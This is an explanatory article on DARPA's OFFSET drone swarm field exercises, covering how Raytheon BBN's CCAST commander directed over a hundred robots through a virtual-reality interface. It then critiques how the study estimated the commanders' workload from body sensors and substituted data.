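# Measured operator workload in DARPA's OFFSET drone swarm field exercises

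## The OFFSET exercises and the question they posed

OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) was a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid two teams to build swarms of small flying and ground robots and run mock missions with them in the artificial towns where the US Army practises urban combat. The companies leading the teams reported afterwards that one person had directed well over a hundred vehicles. At the last exercise, in November 2021, researchers on one of the teams took measurements to find out whether a person can do that without becoming overwhelmed. They put body sensors on the two people who took turns commanding the swarm, asked them roughly every ten minutes how hard they were working, and logged their orders to the robots.

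### What DARPA wanted

Tall buildings and narrow streets block soldiers' view and their radios, and troops in a foreign city may know little about the ground ahead, so it can help to send small robots first. The announcement that opened the programme, DARPA's *OFFSET Envisions Swarm Capabilities for Small Urban Ground Units* (2016), named the control of large groups as the main bottleneck. Robots were already becoming cheaper and more capable, but troops had no good way to manage scores of them together and few tactics for using them. DARPA at first described groups of more than 100 robots, while its programme page, DARPA's *OFFSET*, describes infantry units with 250 or more and an interface for monitoring and directing potentially hundreds of vehicles in real time. The interface was modelled on a sports playbook, from which the user picks a prepared play and adjusts it to the situation.

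Simple arithmetic explains the emphasis on the interface. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number of similar robots that one person can run at once. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the Northrop Grumman team's account of its own system, give it as

$\text{fan-out} = (NT + IT)/IT$

where NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to deal with it. A robot that manages alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention gives a fan-out of ten. Most of the drones at OFFSET could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Suppose that each of them could work unattended for the full 20 minutes: a person looking after 100 of them one by one would have about 12 seconds for each. Nobody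 can brief a robot on a building search in 12 seconds, over and over, for hours. The way out is to make the robots more autonomous, which lengthens the neglect time, and to address one order to many vehicles, which spreads the interaction time among them.

Timothy Chung, who managed OFFSET for DARPA, had earlier worked on the nearest precedent, a smaller system in which two people controlled fifty drones.

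### The teams

In October 2017 DARPA announced contracts for two "swarm systems integrators", led by Raytheon BBN Technologies and Northrop Grumman. According to DARPA's *OFFSET “Sprinters” Encouraged to Share Innovative Ideas for Swarm Systems* (2017), each had to produce a complete system: software, a simulator, an interface, a fleet of real robots, and a shared library of tactics. In OFFSET, a tactic is an order for one or more vehicles to perform a behaviour, such as surveying a building.

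Raytheon BBN's team, which included Oregon State University and the company SIFT, called its system Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST). One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and issued all the orders to the CCAST swarm. Northrop Grumman also had a swarm commander, who decided what to do, but a second person, the operator, entered the orders. All the sensor measurements come from CCAST.

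DARPA supplemented the two integrators with a changing group of "sprinters", companies and university groups that each spent about six months on a narrow problem and then plugged the result into one of the integrators' systems. In *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing given near the end of the programme, Chung (2021) counted 35 such efforts over five rounds. Some were directly relevant to how much a commander has to do. Heron Systems, for instance, wrote software that let Northrop Grumman's robots auction tasks among themselves, so that a robot out of contact with its operator could still pick up work through its neighbours. Others dealt with logistics. Sentien Robotics built a trailer that stored, launched, recovered and recharged drones.

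### From 50 robots to 250

DARPA planned to raise the difficulty in three steps, according to Chung's briefing. Teams would first isolate an urban objective with 50 robots, covering about two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. They would then conduct an urban raid with 100 robots, covering four blocks in one to two hours. In the final mission, they would "seize key urban terrain" with 250 robots, covering eight blocks in four to six hours.

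The early exercises followed this plan closely. DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019) reported that at Fort Benning in June 2019, the teams had runs of up to half an hour to find and surround a mock city hall, secure an objective inside it and watch the surrounding streets. Six months later, at Camp Shelby, they moved on to the raid.

The vehicle counts below come from Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, which also reports the workload measurements. The counts cover only CCAST, from the third exercise on.

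| Exercise | Date | Place | CCAST's real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | Fire department training site, New York (indoors) | – |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | – |
| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | – |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | up to 55 aerial, 30 ground |
| FX-4 | August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | up to 50 aerial, 60 ground |
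| FX-5 | planned for January 2021 | planned for Camp Shelby | cancelled (COVID-19) |
| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Kentucky and Tennessee | up to 139 aerial, 44 ground |

(Taranta and colleagues date FX-4 to June 2020. Chung gives exact days, 1 to 12 August, and the table follows him.)

The numbers in the last row describe CCAST's entire fleet rather than the size of a swarm in action, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). The fleet had 183 vehicles, costing between about $750 and $3,900 each. The team had meant to bring at least 250 but could not, for reasons outside its control. The number of vehicles that took part varied between shifts, which were continuous sessions of operating the swarm. CCAST also added virtual vehicles, simulated robots that appeared beside the real ones in the commander's display and took the same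 orders. Adams and colleagues report up to 100 of these, although they list 125 for one shift.

CCAST's final exercise therefore had fewer real robots and shorter shifts than planned, with the longest shifts lasting 3.5 hours instead of four to six. It was still far larger than anything the team had done before. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* (2022) reported that one operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated drones with Raytheon's system, and that one Northrop Grumman user controlled 174 vehicles.

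The exercises differed in more than the number of vehicles. Each took place in a different town, with new robot models and a harder scenario. FX-4 used 811 printed tags to represent people and objects, and FX-6 used 1,901. If a commander found FX-6 harder than FX-4, the size of the swarm would be only one of several possible reasons.

### A mission at Fort Campbell

The site at Fort Campbell is roughly 300 metres across and has about 45 buildings, including a church, a mosque and an embassy, with trees and power lines between them. In the FX-6 scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion somewhere in the town, and friendly forces had a foothold on its southern edge.

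CCAST began each shift with a mission plan, a set of tactics that the team had prepared in advance and the commander released in stages. In the first phase, the swarm gathered intelligence, mainly by surveying buildings. Brown and Adams describe four drones with forward-facing cameras surveying the sides of a building, dropping to within a few metres of the ground, while a fifth with a downward-facing camera surveyed the roof. At five drones per building, surveying the whole town at once would have needed about 225, which gives some idea of why DARPA wanted such large numbers. In the second phase, the commander used what the swarm had found to locate a high-value target, and in the third, sent vehicles to secure it. The later phases were hard for the robots, and Northrop Grumman's team took part mainly in the first because its ground vehicles could not steer precisely enough to get through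 doorways.

The exercises used AprilTags, printed square patterns much like QR codes, in place of real enemies and bombs. A Navy experimentation team put them on walls, roofs and boxes and inside buildings. A tag could stand for a civilian, a hostile fighter, an explosive device, a medic, a coded piece of intelligence or a building's number. When a robot's camera detected a tag, its software identified the object by matching the pattern to a list. Many tags had a smaller one nested inside. From a distance a drone could detect only the outer pattern, which typically meant just "person" or "object". It had to come closer to detect the inner one, which showed whether the person or object was friendly, harmless or hostile.

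Because of the tags, neither the robots nor the commander had to judge from blurred video whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter or a bystander. They would have to in a real operation, so the commander's job was probably easier in the exercises.

Some of the tags had a small computer with a Bluetooth radio beside them, which could neutralise a robot that came within range of a "bomb" or a "hostile". A neutralised robot was treated as out of action for the mission. Every CCAST vehicle carried a simulated payload, either electronic, for disabling explosive devices, or anti-personnel, for securing adversaries. With the right payload, it could neutralise the threat first. Neutralising some targets required several robots with the right mix of payloads at the same time.

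A neutralised vehicle dropped its task but could still move. Ground vehicles drove to a medic if the swarm had found one, and otherwise returned to the launch area. Drones flew back to the launch area and landed. At FX-6, vehicles were neutralised so fast that the organisers introduced a "mobile medic", a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and revived the drones on the ground. For safety, the medic had to wait until many drones had landed. The commander therefore had a swarm that repeatedly shrank and then recovered in batches, while vehicles also kept returning for fresh batteries.

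### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to the person's capacity. Adams and colleagues divide it into five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The division matters because tasks interfere most when they draw on the same resource. Listening to a radio message while watching a map is easier than watching two maps, so a rise in total workload does not necessarily mean worse performance.

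An operator is overloaded when the demands of the work exceed what they can meet. In the FX-6 study, overload means an estimated overall workload of 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 100. Julie Adams, the study's first author, said in an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that a few minutes of overload can pass without harm. When overload is sustained, she said, the person tires quickly, their stress probably rises, and they become less able to monitor the vehicles and deploy them safely.

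Too little work, or underload, can also harm performance. The usual explanation is that attention drifts when nothing demands it, so someone who has been idle for an hour is slow to notice a problem and catch up on what is happening. This is a realistic danger for anyone supervising machines that mostly run themselves, and more autonomy makes it worse.

Situation awareness is different from workload. It means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A group of drones flying back to the launch area at Fort Campbell might have finished their survey, run low on battery or been hit by a simulated threat. Each case calls for a different response, and a commander who mistakes one for another may believe that a street is clear when no robot ever reached it. Contact with the vehicles was also intermittent, because CCAST's radio network needed a clear line from each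 robot to a base station and buildings repeatedly blocked it. A low workload score alone cannot show that one person was managing the swarm well, because a commander could be quite comfortable and still have a poor understanding of what the swarm was doing.

Adams had asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes at the earlier exercises too. But in the published study, she and her colleagues call the evidence from those exercises "qualitative", and it supports the fairly loose claim that one person was able to deploy the swarm and pursue the mission's goals. They added body sensors only at FX-6, the first time they had used that equipment outside a laboratory. No sensor readings exist from the smaller swarms at Camp Shelby or Lewis-McChord, so nobody can trace how measured workload changed as the swarm grew between 2019 and 2021.

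## What the swarm commander did

For most of FX-6, the CCAST commander stood in a cinder-block room on the second floor of a building in the mock town, wearing a headset that blocked out the room. The commander could hear drones taking off and landing but could not see any vehicles. Some of the orders came from other people. Adams and colleagues mention a team member who decided which plans and tactics to issue, and who might ask for a survey of a certain building in the northwest corner. The commander had to turn that request into an order the swarm could carry out, and then track what happened.

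### A model town inside a headset

The commander used I3, a program that Walker, Hamell and colleagues designed at SIFT and built in a video-game engine. They describe it in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (2023). Walker and Hamell also co-wrote the workload study. I3 displayed the site as a sand table, the military name for a scale model of terrain used to plan operations. The team assembled the model from public elevation data, building outlines and a detailed 3D mesh made from photographs that were often only a few days old.

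The commander used the left-hand controller to drag, turn and resize the model of the town, and the right-hand controller to point at things and open menus. A flat map, though simpler, shows the sides of buildings poorly and makes drones at different heights over the same spot overlap. I3 also had an X-ray mode that cut away walls, and at FX-6 the model included floor plans. The commander could jump to saved viewpoints but had little use for them, because sudden jumps in virtual reality are disorienting and it takes time to recover.

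Each vehicle appeared as a small model of a drone or a rover. Pointing at it brought up its planned route and a symbol showing its payload, camera direction, battery level, radio link, current tactic and whether it was real or virtual. Vehicles working on the same tactic shared a colour and formed a cloud that the commander could select as one object.

The robots processed their camera images on board. Shane Clark, who led the CCAST team at Raytheon BBN, explained in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the robots never transmitted raw pictures, only notices that they had found something, such as a door or a hazard. I3 then put an icon at the estimated position. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises, but the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles kept losing contact. The commander therefore had no video to watch and no pictures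 to check the icons against.

I3 drew a threat ring around each hostile or bomb to show the distance at which it could neutralise a vehicle. The rings had a fixed size, but the actual range of the Bluetooth signal varied with walls and reflections. A vehicle could therefore be neutralised while outside the ring, or come close to a target and fail to affect it. Walker and colleagues report that this often confused the commander.

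I3 typically received hundreds of updates a second, far more than anyone could read, so the designers decided in advance what to leave out. I3 hid the tags that only helped robots to navigate. It showed civilians only when the commander moved in close, but showed hostiles and other hazards at any distance. The commander could also switch classes of objects on and off. A strip at the top of the view gave the number of vehicles of each type, the state of the data link and any urgent news. A tracker strapped to the commander's chest allowed I3 to keep a panel on the left listing the tactics in progress and another on the right listing hazards and whether anyone had dealt with them.

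Sound was meant to reduce the commander's visual workload. A synthetic voice announced when a tactic started, finished or failed, and other sounds marked new hazards and lost vehicles. In the field, the commander frequently ignored these alerts. The rooms had bad acoustics, and the commander was already talking with the experimenter and the safety crew. The sound for a newly found tag had been useful when tags were sparse but became annoying when there were hundreds. Missing the alerts mattered most when the commander zoomed in on one vehicle, because the headset's narrow field of view left the rest of the swarm out of view and the sounds were meant to make up for that.

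### Mission plans and signals

DARPA's programme slides extended the sports comparison by describing the mission as the game and tactics as the plays, with each play drawing on simpler behaviours and skills. CCAST used mission plans to line up many plays before the mission began.

A plan was a tree of nodes, each holding one or more tactics. A node could start at the beginning of the mission, when an earlier node finished, or when the commander gave a signal. I3 displayed the tree in the air above the model town, with each signal as a red button under a raised cover. When the commander held the controller over a node, the vehicles and areas involved lit up below.

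Most plans began with surveys and had a separate signal for each part of town, which reduced the risk of drones colliding on their way out or back. During one shift on 17 November, the commander set a large group moving with just three signals. CCAST had switched to 125 virtual vehicles because of network trouble. At 1 p.m. one signal sent vehicles to the west side, and about a minute later two more sent others to the east side and the centre.

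In the interview for Oregon State University, Adams compared releasing a plan to hitting a button. The commander still had to decide when to release it, and first had to confirm that nobody in the launch area was too close to the vehicles. I3 offered no real way to amend a plan once the mission was under way, so if a survey found something unexpected, the commander usually had to respond with new tactics. The swarm worked through much of the plan early in a shift, and after that the commander composed orders.

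### Choosing vehicles for a tactic

Every order specified, in the same sequence, which drones should act, what they should do, and where or to what. This format came from a plan to let the commander speak to the swarm. The designers dropped speech input because recognition kept failing in the field, but the fixed sequence remained as a kind of checklist.

The commander could fill in every item through a full menu. It was quicker to point at a building or vehicle and open a short menu with some items already filled in. For the simplest orders, the commander needed only one choice from the short menu, and I3 used default values for the rest.

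To order the usual five-drone survey of Building 12, for example, the commander could list individual vehicles, give a group label or leave a blank for the dispatcher to fill in.

To select drones by name, the commander finds five with the right cameras, checks that each is free, charged and in contact, and adds them to the order one at a time. This method gives the most control but takes the longest, and the commander cannot watch much else in the meantime.

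**By group label.** If five suitable drones already share a label, the commander can give the label instead, and every vehicle with that label accepts the order. This is much faster, but the commander has to remember which vehicles are in the group. A group with no downward-facing camera cannot survey the roof, and a group that has just flown one survey may not have enough battery for another.

To survey Building 12, the commander clicks on the building and then on the survey tactic, without having to choose the vehicles. The dispatcher picks the closest free vehicles that have the right cameras and enough charge, and reports a failure if it cannot find enough of them.

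For the whole town, the two-click method would take about 90 clicks. Doing it by name would mean selecting all 225 drones individually and checking whether each was fit to fly.

Despite that difference, commanders sometimes chose vehicles by name, though the designers had hoped this would rarely be necessary. The dispatcher could not detect some vehicle faults, so it might select the closest available drone even though the commander had seen that drone fail to respond earlier in the shift. It also treated virtual vehicles exactly like real ones and sometimes mixed the two in one tactic, so the safety spotters outside did not know how many drones to expect overhead. Some objectives also required a real robot. In these cases the commander had to go back to picking vehicles, which both commanders later said added to their workload.

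### From the order to the result

After the dispatcher passed on the order for Building 12, the five drones took off and climbed to randomly assigned altitudes, between 25 and 50 metres at FX-6. Each drone planned its route on its own computer. According to Brown and Adams, the planning method was partly random, so different drones found different paths. They flew above the roofs and treetops, came down to survey the building, and reported any tags they detected. The commander saw new icons appear on the model and the tactic disappear when it was complete.

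The commander did not have to steer at any point in this process. The software also handled many of the things that commonly went wrong or came to an end during a shift:

| Event | What happened without an order | What the commander could do |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle received a tactic | It planned a route around obstacles and other vehicles | Monitor progress |
| Something blocked its route | It kept searching for another route | Order Nudge, Stop or return-to-launch |
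| A drone's battery ran low | It flew back, and the dispatcher could send a replacement | Use it again once the field crew had changed the battery |
| A simulated threat neutralised a vehicle | It left its task and headed for a medic or the launch area | Find other vehicles for the task |
| A vehicle finished its tactic | Drones flew back to their launch spots, while ground vehicles waited where they were | Assign a new tactic |

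How a drone with a low battery was replaced depended on its task. If the task needed a drone present at all times, the drone requested a replacement and stayed until it arrived. If the task could be interrupted, the drone returned the task to the dispatcher and left immediately, and the dispatcher launched another drone to continue it. The commander did not have to watch for low batteries in either case.

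Blocked vehicles required more judgement from the commander. A drone that could not find a clear path restarted its search after ten seconds. After 30 seconds without success, it reset its route planner completely and began again. It could repeat this until its battery ran low and it flew home. The commander could intervene with a Nudge, which moved the vehicle a set distance, upward in the case of a drone, before it planned a new route. The more drastic Stop ended the vehicle's tactic, and the commander then gave it a new one or ordered it to return to launch.

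It was often better for the commander to wait before giving another order. Walker and colleagues use the term "neglect benevolence" for cases where a swarm benefits from neglect, whereas in the fan-out formula neglect is at best harmless. Vehicles that are still sorting themselves out after one order may have to start over if they get another, so a commander who keeps correcting them can make things worse. CCAST's commanders normally gave a newly launched group time to find routes and clear its own blockages, but they could not wait for long because hovering drained the drones' batteries.

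### Groups and exceptions

The operator commanded the swarm as a group at the start of a shift, but Walker and colleagues say the later stages "often devolved" into giving tasks to individual vehicles. Clark told Popular Science that the operator dealt with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals", and the article adds that the operator gave no direct orders to individual drones, but this is accurate only for the start of a shift. Walker and colleagues' account deserves more weight because they designed I3 to avoid the tasking of individual vehicles and had little reason to exaggerate how often it happened.

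The mission was part of the cause. Surveying a district suits a large group, but neutralising a bomb in a doorway requires moving one particular robot to one particular spot. The team automated some of this work. For instance, the commander could use one order instead of three to have a group of vehicles surround a hazard, descend towards it and then try to neutralise it. In other cases the commander had to guide a vehicle from waypoint to waypoint.

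The other cause was breakdowns, which accumulated during a shift. A vehicle that had stopped moving might have crashed, lost its radio link or suffered a hardware fault, and the commander often had to guess which. A vehicle could also fail to act on a new order because it was still carrying out one of higher priority. The designers added a display of each vehicle's queue of tactics so that the commander could see when this was happening. They concluded that they should have built good tools for controlling single vehicles first, then added swarm-level orders as the automation became more reliable.

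Walker and colleagues borrow an idea from computer science to describe how the demands on a commander's attention grow with the size of the swarm. The effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if one person steers each separately, but it might hardly grow at all if the swarm behaves as a single unit. CCAST's commander was somewhere in between. A survey order took two clicks whether the swarm had 50 vehicles or 200, but a larger fleet will usually have more breakdowns, and each one may need individual attention. Adding vehicles therefore probably made the job harder, but by much less than adding the same number of separately piloted drones would have.

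Walker and colleagues report that one commander controlled up to 226 vehicles at FX-6. That figure counts every vehicle connected to the commander's interface, and most of them needed no individual attention at any given moment. It must include virtual vehicles, since CCAST's whole fleet had only 183 real ones. It also includes idle vehicles, some held in reserve and others unable to respond because of faults that the commander did not know about.

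The number of orders comes closer to measuring what the commander did. Walker and colleagues counted an average of 147 tactics per shift at FX-6, compared with 33 at FX-4. Over a two-hour shift, 147 tactics would be about one every 49 seconds. Walker and colleagues attribute the faster tasking of vehicles mainly to better menus and an improved display of the mission plan. That is plausible, but Stop and return-to-launch also counted as tactics, so the total includes orders the commander gave because something had gone wrong.

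## How workload was estimated from body sensors

At FX-6, Adams and colleagues tried to estimate the commander's workload from heartbeat, breathing, posture and voice, and from the noise in the room. Counting orders would not measure workload, because two commanders could issue the same 147 tactics in a shift and one could find it far more demanding. Sensors suit a field exercise because they run continuously without interrupting the commander. They don't measure workload directly, so an algorithm has to infer it from their readings. The algorithm used at FX-6 had been trained on data from people doing a different job.

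### The two commanders

Both commanders were between 31 and 40, had at least a bachelor's degree and had worked on CCAST since October 2017. They had helped develop the system, used I3 for three to eight hours a week and played video games for about as long. Commander 1 had commanded at every field exercise, while Commander 2 had attended only FX-3 and FX-6.

Adams and colleagues give four reasons for using team members rather than outsiders: the size of the swarm, the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. These are good reasons, since a mistaken order could launch drones while people were working among them, and the team was still changing the software during the exercise. But the choice limits how far the measurements apply to other people. Both commanders had years of experience with the system and knew its faults, so a soldier with a week's training would probably have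 found the same shifts harder.

The commanders also worked long days, which may have made the job harder. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. A commander who was off shift often helped set out vehicles, and both commanders frequently went back to developing the system after a shift.

Commander 1 wore the sensors on seven shifts and Commander 2 on five. Four of those twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room on 11 November, when rain kept the team indoors and every vehicle was virtual. Because there were only two commanders, and they never commanded the same shift under the same conditions, nobody can cleanly separate differences between them from differences between their shifts.

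### From heartbeat to score

The commanders wore a chest strap under their clothes. It measured heart rate, breathing rate, posture and heart-rate variability, which is the variation in the time between beats and tends to shrink under mental effort. A headset microphone recorded their speech, and a noise meter stood on the table. Before each shift, the experimenter checked the readings, and the commander spoke a test sentence into the microphone. A badly placed strap typically gave a heart rate of 50 or less instead of about 80, so the experimenter learned what was usual for each commander.

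Jamison Heard and Julie Adams developed the algorithm so that a machine could adjust its behaviour to the state of the person working with it (Heard, 2019, *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture*). For example, an overloaded person might get more automation, or a visual alert instead of a spoken one. This is why the algorithm estimates each component of workload separately.

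The estimation method works on 30 seconds of data at a time. For each signal, it calculates the mean, the variance, the slope (the straight-line change over the whole window) and the average gradient (the average change from one second to the next). The slope and gradient help distinguish a rising heart rate from one that is simply high.

These numbers go into neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to turn a set of inputs into an output. Each measured component has its own network and its own inputs:

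| Component | Inputs | Data available on the twelve shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, heart-rate variability, noise | Body signals on all twelve, but few real noise readings |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing rate, posture | All twelve |
| Speech | Speech rate, loudness, pitch, whether the person is speaking | Six |
| Auditory | Noise | Some real readings on five |
| Visual | Eye tracking | None |

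The algorithm estimates workload every five seconds from a 30-second window of sensor data, so consecutive windows share 25 seconds. One burst of activity can therefore raise several estimates in a row. The study's 12,181 usable estimates cover about 17 hours but amount to far fewer independent observations.

The algorithm adds the components with equal weight to get a total, so components with longer scales can affect it more. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) gives a range of 0 to 22 for cognitive workload, 0 to 12 for physical, and 0 to 4 each for speech and auditory. A commander who talks without pause therefore adds at most 4 points for speech, which is less than moderately hard thinking adds.

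### What the networks learned from

Training a network requires examples labelled with the correct output. A person's true workload can't be measured directly, so Heard and Adams took their labels from IMPRINT Pro, a task-modelling program developed for the US Army. An analyst lists the tasks in a job, gives each a start and stop time, and assigns it a value for each kind of demand. A conversation, for instance, has a speech value of 4.0. The program combines the values of the tasks in progress to produce a workload curve over time. During training, a network receives the body signals of someone doing those tasks and learns to output the workload that IMPRINT Pro predicted.

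IMPRINT Pro's prediction depends only on the task, so a nervous beginner and a bored expert get the same value if they do the same things at the same times. Agreement with IMPRINT Pro therefore shows that the algorithm can recover how demanding a task was designed to be. For this reason, *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (Giolando and Adams, 2025), a later study from the same laboratory, calls the predicted values "pseudo ground truth".

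The overload threshold of 60 also comes from IMPRINT Pro, which has no underload threshold. Heard and colleagues used their earlier laboratory results to calculate an underload threshold of 25 or less, and found that 60 also worked for overload. Adams and colleagues used both thresholds at FX-6 and classed workload between them as normal.

*A Diagnostic Human Workload Assessment Algorithm for Human-Robot Teams* (Heard, Heald and colleagues, 2018) reports high accuracy for an earlier version of the algorithm in two laboratory experiments. In one, 18 people worked alongside a wheeled robot on four 15-minute emergency-response tasks, such as searching a hallway for hazardous items or sampling contaminants. Each task had either low or high workload. In the other, 30 people supervised a simulated aircraft for three 15-minute trials designed to produce underload, normal load and overload. Accuracy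 was measured as how often the algorithm identified the intended level, including when it was moved from one kind of work to the other.

| Trained on | Tested on | Cognitive | Physical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Aircraft | 97.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Robot partner | Robot partner | 95.8% | 90.4% | 95.7% |
| Aircraft | Robot partner | 88.2% | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| Robot partner | Aircraft | 63.1% | 65.5% | 66.7% |

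The overall figures are partly circular because, in this version, the visual, speech and auditory values came directly from the IMPRINT Pro model, which was also the standard used to check the estimates.

The last row is the most relevant to FX-6. After training on the robot-partner tasks, the algorithm could not recognise overload in the aircraft task at all, probably because none of its training tasks had been that demanding. Yet its overall estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's values. An algorithm moved to a new job may therefore be good at showing when workload rose but poor at showing whether it crossed a fixed threshold. The remedy is to include the new job in the training data. When the researchers trained the algorithm on both kinds of work, overall accuracy recovered to 95% or more.

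### From one aircraft to a swarm

Adams and colleagues could not apply that remedy because the missions changed too much from shift to shift to model in advance. Instead, they reused networks from the SAHRTA experiment, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. They acknowledge that this task was very different from commanding a swarm but considered it the closest match they had.

The SAHRTA participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, reset lights and gauges, managed fuel pumps and answered radio calls. The screens stood apart, so participants had to walk between them. One light or gauge went out of range each minute in the underload condition, compared with twenty in the overload condition. For the ten of 18 participants who worked without adaptive help, average estimated workload, before any conversion to a scale of 100, rose from 9.8 in underload to 28.7 in normal load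 and 44.0 in overload. Their performance fell from 0.85 to 0.72 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect, and their own ratings of workload rose. These changes in performance and ratings are better evidence for the workload estimates than agreement with IMPRINT Pro alone, because they did not come from that model.

But the laboratory software, unlike the FX-6 software, identified the participant's current task by tracking the last joystick or keyboard input. It then calculated how much cognitive, physical and auditory demand the task should involve, and passed those figures to the networks. Heard and colleagues describe the figures as "required for accurate workload estimates". At FX-6, Adams and colleagues set them all to zero, as the algorithm allows for unfamiliar settings. They expect that the estimates would improve if the software could recognise the commander's current task.

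The networks were also trained on other people's body signals. Heard, Baskaran and Adams (2022), in *Predicting task performance for intelligent human-machine interactions*, note that these signals differ between people and, in the same person, from day to day. They also describe an experiment with the aircraft task in which each level of workload lasted five minutes, because body signals take about that long to reflect a change. At Fort Campbell, a commander's activity could change completely within a minute, so a peak in the estimates may be a delayed response to something the commander had already finished.

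### Filling in the missing components

The study estimated visual workload without a sensor. I3's headset had no eye tracker, and the laboratory's own eye tracker did not fit underneath it. The team discussed buying a different headset but gave it low priority. The lack of eye tracking is the most serious gap, because the commander spent the shift looking at a model town full of moving symbols.

Speech data were missing from half of the shifts. An equipment component was absent on 11 November, the experimenter made an error on the 12th, and the system recorded only two minutes of speech on the afternoon of the 18th.

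A factory setting made the noise meter stop recording partway through sessions, and resetting it did not help. Five of the twelve shifts had some good readings, which made up 21.9% of those shifts' data points and averaged 60.75 decibels, about the level of normal conversation. Adams and colleagues replaced every bad reading with a random draw from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the good readings, and kept the draws within the good readings' range. On the other seven shifts, all the noise values came from this curve.

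For the missing visual and speech components, they used average values from the IMPRINT Pro model of the aircraft task. They then converted the total to a scale of 100:

$\text{workload} = 100 \times \dfrac{\text{raw estimate} + \text{average values for missing components}}{70.4}$

The raw estimate is the sum of the measured components, and 70.4 is the highest total in the IMPRINT Pro model.

In an invented example, a commander has raw scores of 14 for cognitive workload, 4 for physical, 3 for auditory and 1 for speech, which add up to 22. With an average visual value of 14, the result is 100 × 36/70.4, or about 51. If a group of drones gets stuck and the cognitive score jumps to 20, the result rises to 59.7, just short of overload. If the commander is also searching the display and the true visual value is 21, the correct result is nearly 70, but the formula still gives 59.7 because it uses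 the average visual value. Later the commander has nothing to do, and the measured components fall to a total of 5. The formula gives 27, still in the normal range, because 14 of the 19 raw points are the visual average.

Adams and colleagues used an average for each added component because leaving one out would make every total too low, and using its maximum would make the totals too high. All the components are very unlikely to peak at once, which the researchers' observation of the commanders supported. An average is a sensible compromise for estimating typical workload over a whole shift. Adams and colleagues also point out that the added values have the largest effect when measured workload is low. They replaced the faulty noise readings with random draws, which they judged to represent the site better.

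### What the substitutes did to the scores

The study prints component scores beside the totals for 33 moments on three shifts, which is enough to work out how much each component contributed. For the two shifts with speech data, a fit to those figures gives

$\text{total} \approx 19.5 + 0.36C + 0.20P + 0.10A + 0.06S$

where C, P, A and S are the cognitive, physical, auditory and speech scores, each on a scale of 100. This equation is a recalculation and does not appear in the study. The constant, 19.5, is the substituted visual component. On the third shift, where the speech score was a substitute too, the constant rises to 22.3. With these constants, the equation reproduces 32 of the 33 totals to within half a point.

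The SAHRTA results can be used to test the effect of a fixed visual value. Subtracting the four other components from the average totals leaves a visual value of about 4 in underload, 12 in normal load and 22 in overload. Visual demand accounted for half of the difference between the least and most demanding conditions. The task model supplied this value and could adjust it to the condition. The FX-6 constant corresponds to a value just under 14 at every moment.

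| Laboratory condition | Average score with its own visual value | Average score with the FX-6 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Underload | 14 | 27 |
| Normal load | 41 | 44 |
| Overload | 63 | 51 |

These scores were recalculated on the FX-6 scale. The averages fall into the correct categories with the original visual values, but all three count as normal with the constant. Individual estimates vary around these averages, so some in the overload condition would still exceed 60, but most would not.

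Three of the twelve FX-6 shifts had average scores between 50 and 52. Scored the same way, the laboratory condition designed to be an overload had about the same average. The comparison is rough because the tasks, the people and the quality of the noise data all differed. Still, an average in the normal range does not establish that a shift was less demanding than that condition.

The substitutes made underload almost impossible to detect. At 14:20 on 18 November, when the two commanders were running the swarm together, Commander 1 was doing nothing while waiting for Commander 2 to release the mission plan, yet Commander 1's workload total was 36. About 22 of those points were visual and speech constants, and another 6 came from random noise values. Only 8 depended on the commander's body. Even if those 8 had fallen to zero, the total would have been about 28, still above the underload threshold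 of 25.

The cognitive score at the same moment was only 12 out of 100, so the sensors had detected the lull, but the constants masked it in the total. The study recorded no underload on any shift, but because of how the totals were calculated, that result is very little evidence about whether the commanders were ever bored or inattentive, and the separate cognitive scores are better evidence.

The random noise readings caused a different problem because, unlike real noise, they did not rise when drones took off or several people talked at once. On 18 November, the auditory score stayed between 50 and 59 at all ten reported moments, whether the commander was waiting or busy. Noise is also an input to the cognitive network, so the random values affected the component with the most influence on the total. Adams and colleagues do not separate this effect from that of the heart signals.

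Giolando and Adams have since closed some of these gaps in a laboratory experiment. The 64 participants did a version of the aircraft task while wearing an eye tracker that recorded pupil size, blinks and eye movements. Armband sensors measured fine hand and arm movements, which matter when someone uses hand controllers and which a chest strap largely misses.

### Stress and the physical score

Fear can make a person's heart beat faster even when the work is easy. The algorithm partly protects against mistaking stress for workload by using different signals for different workload components, considering changes as well as levels, and including noise, which does not depend on the commander's body. At FX-6, substituted noise values weakened the last protection.

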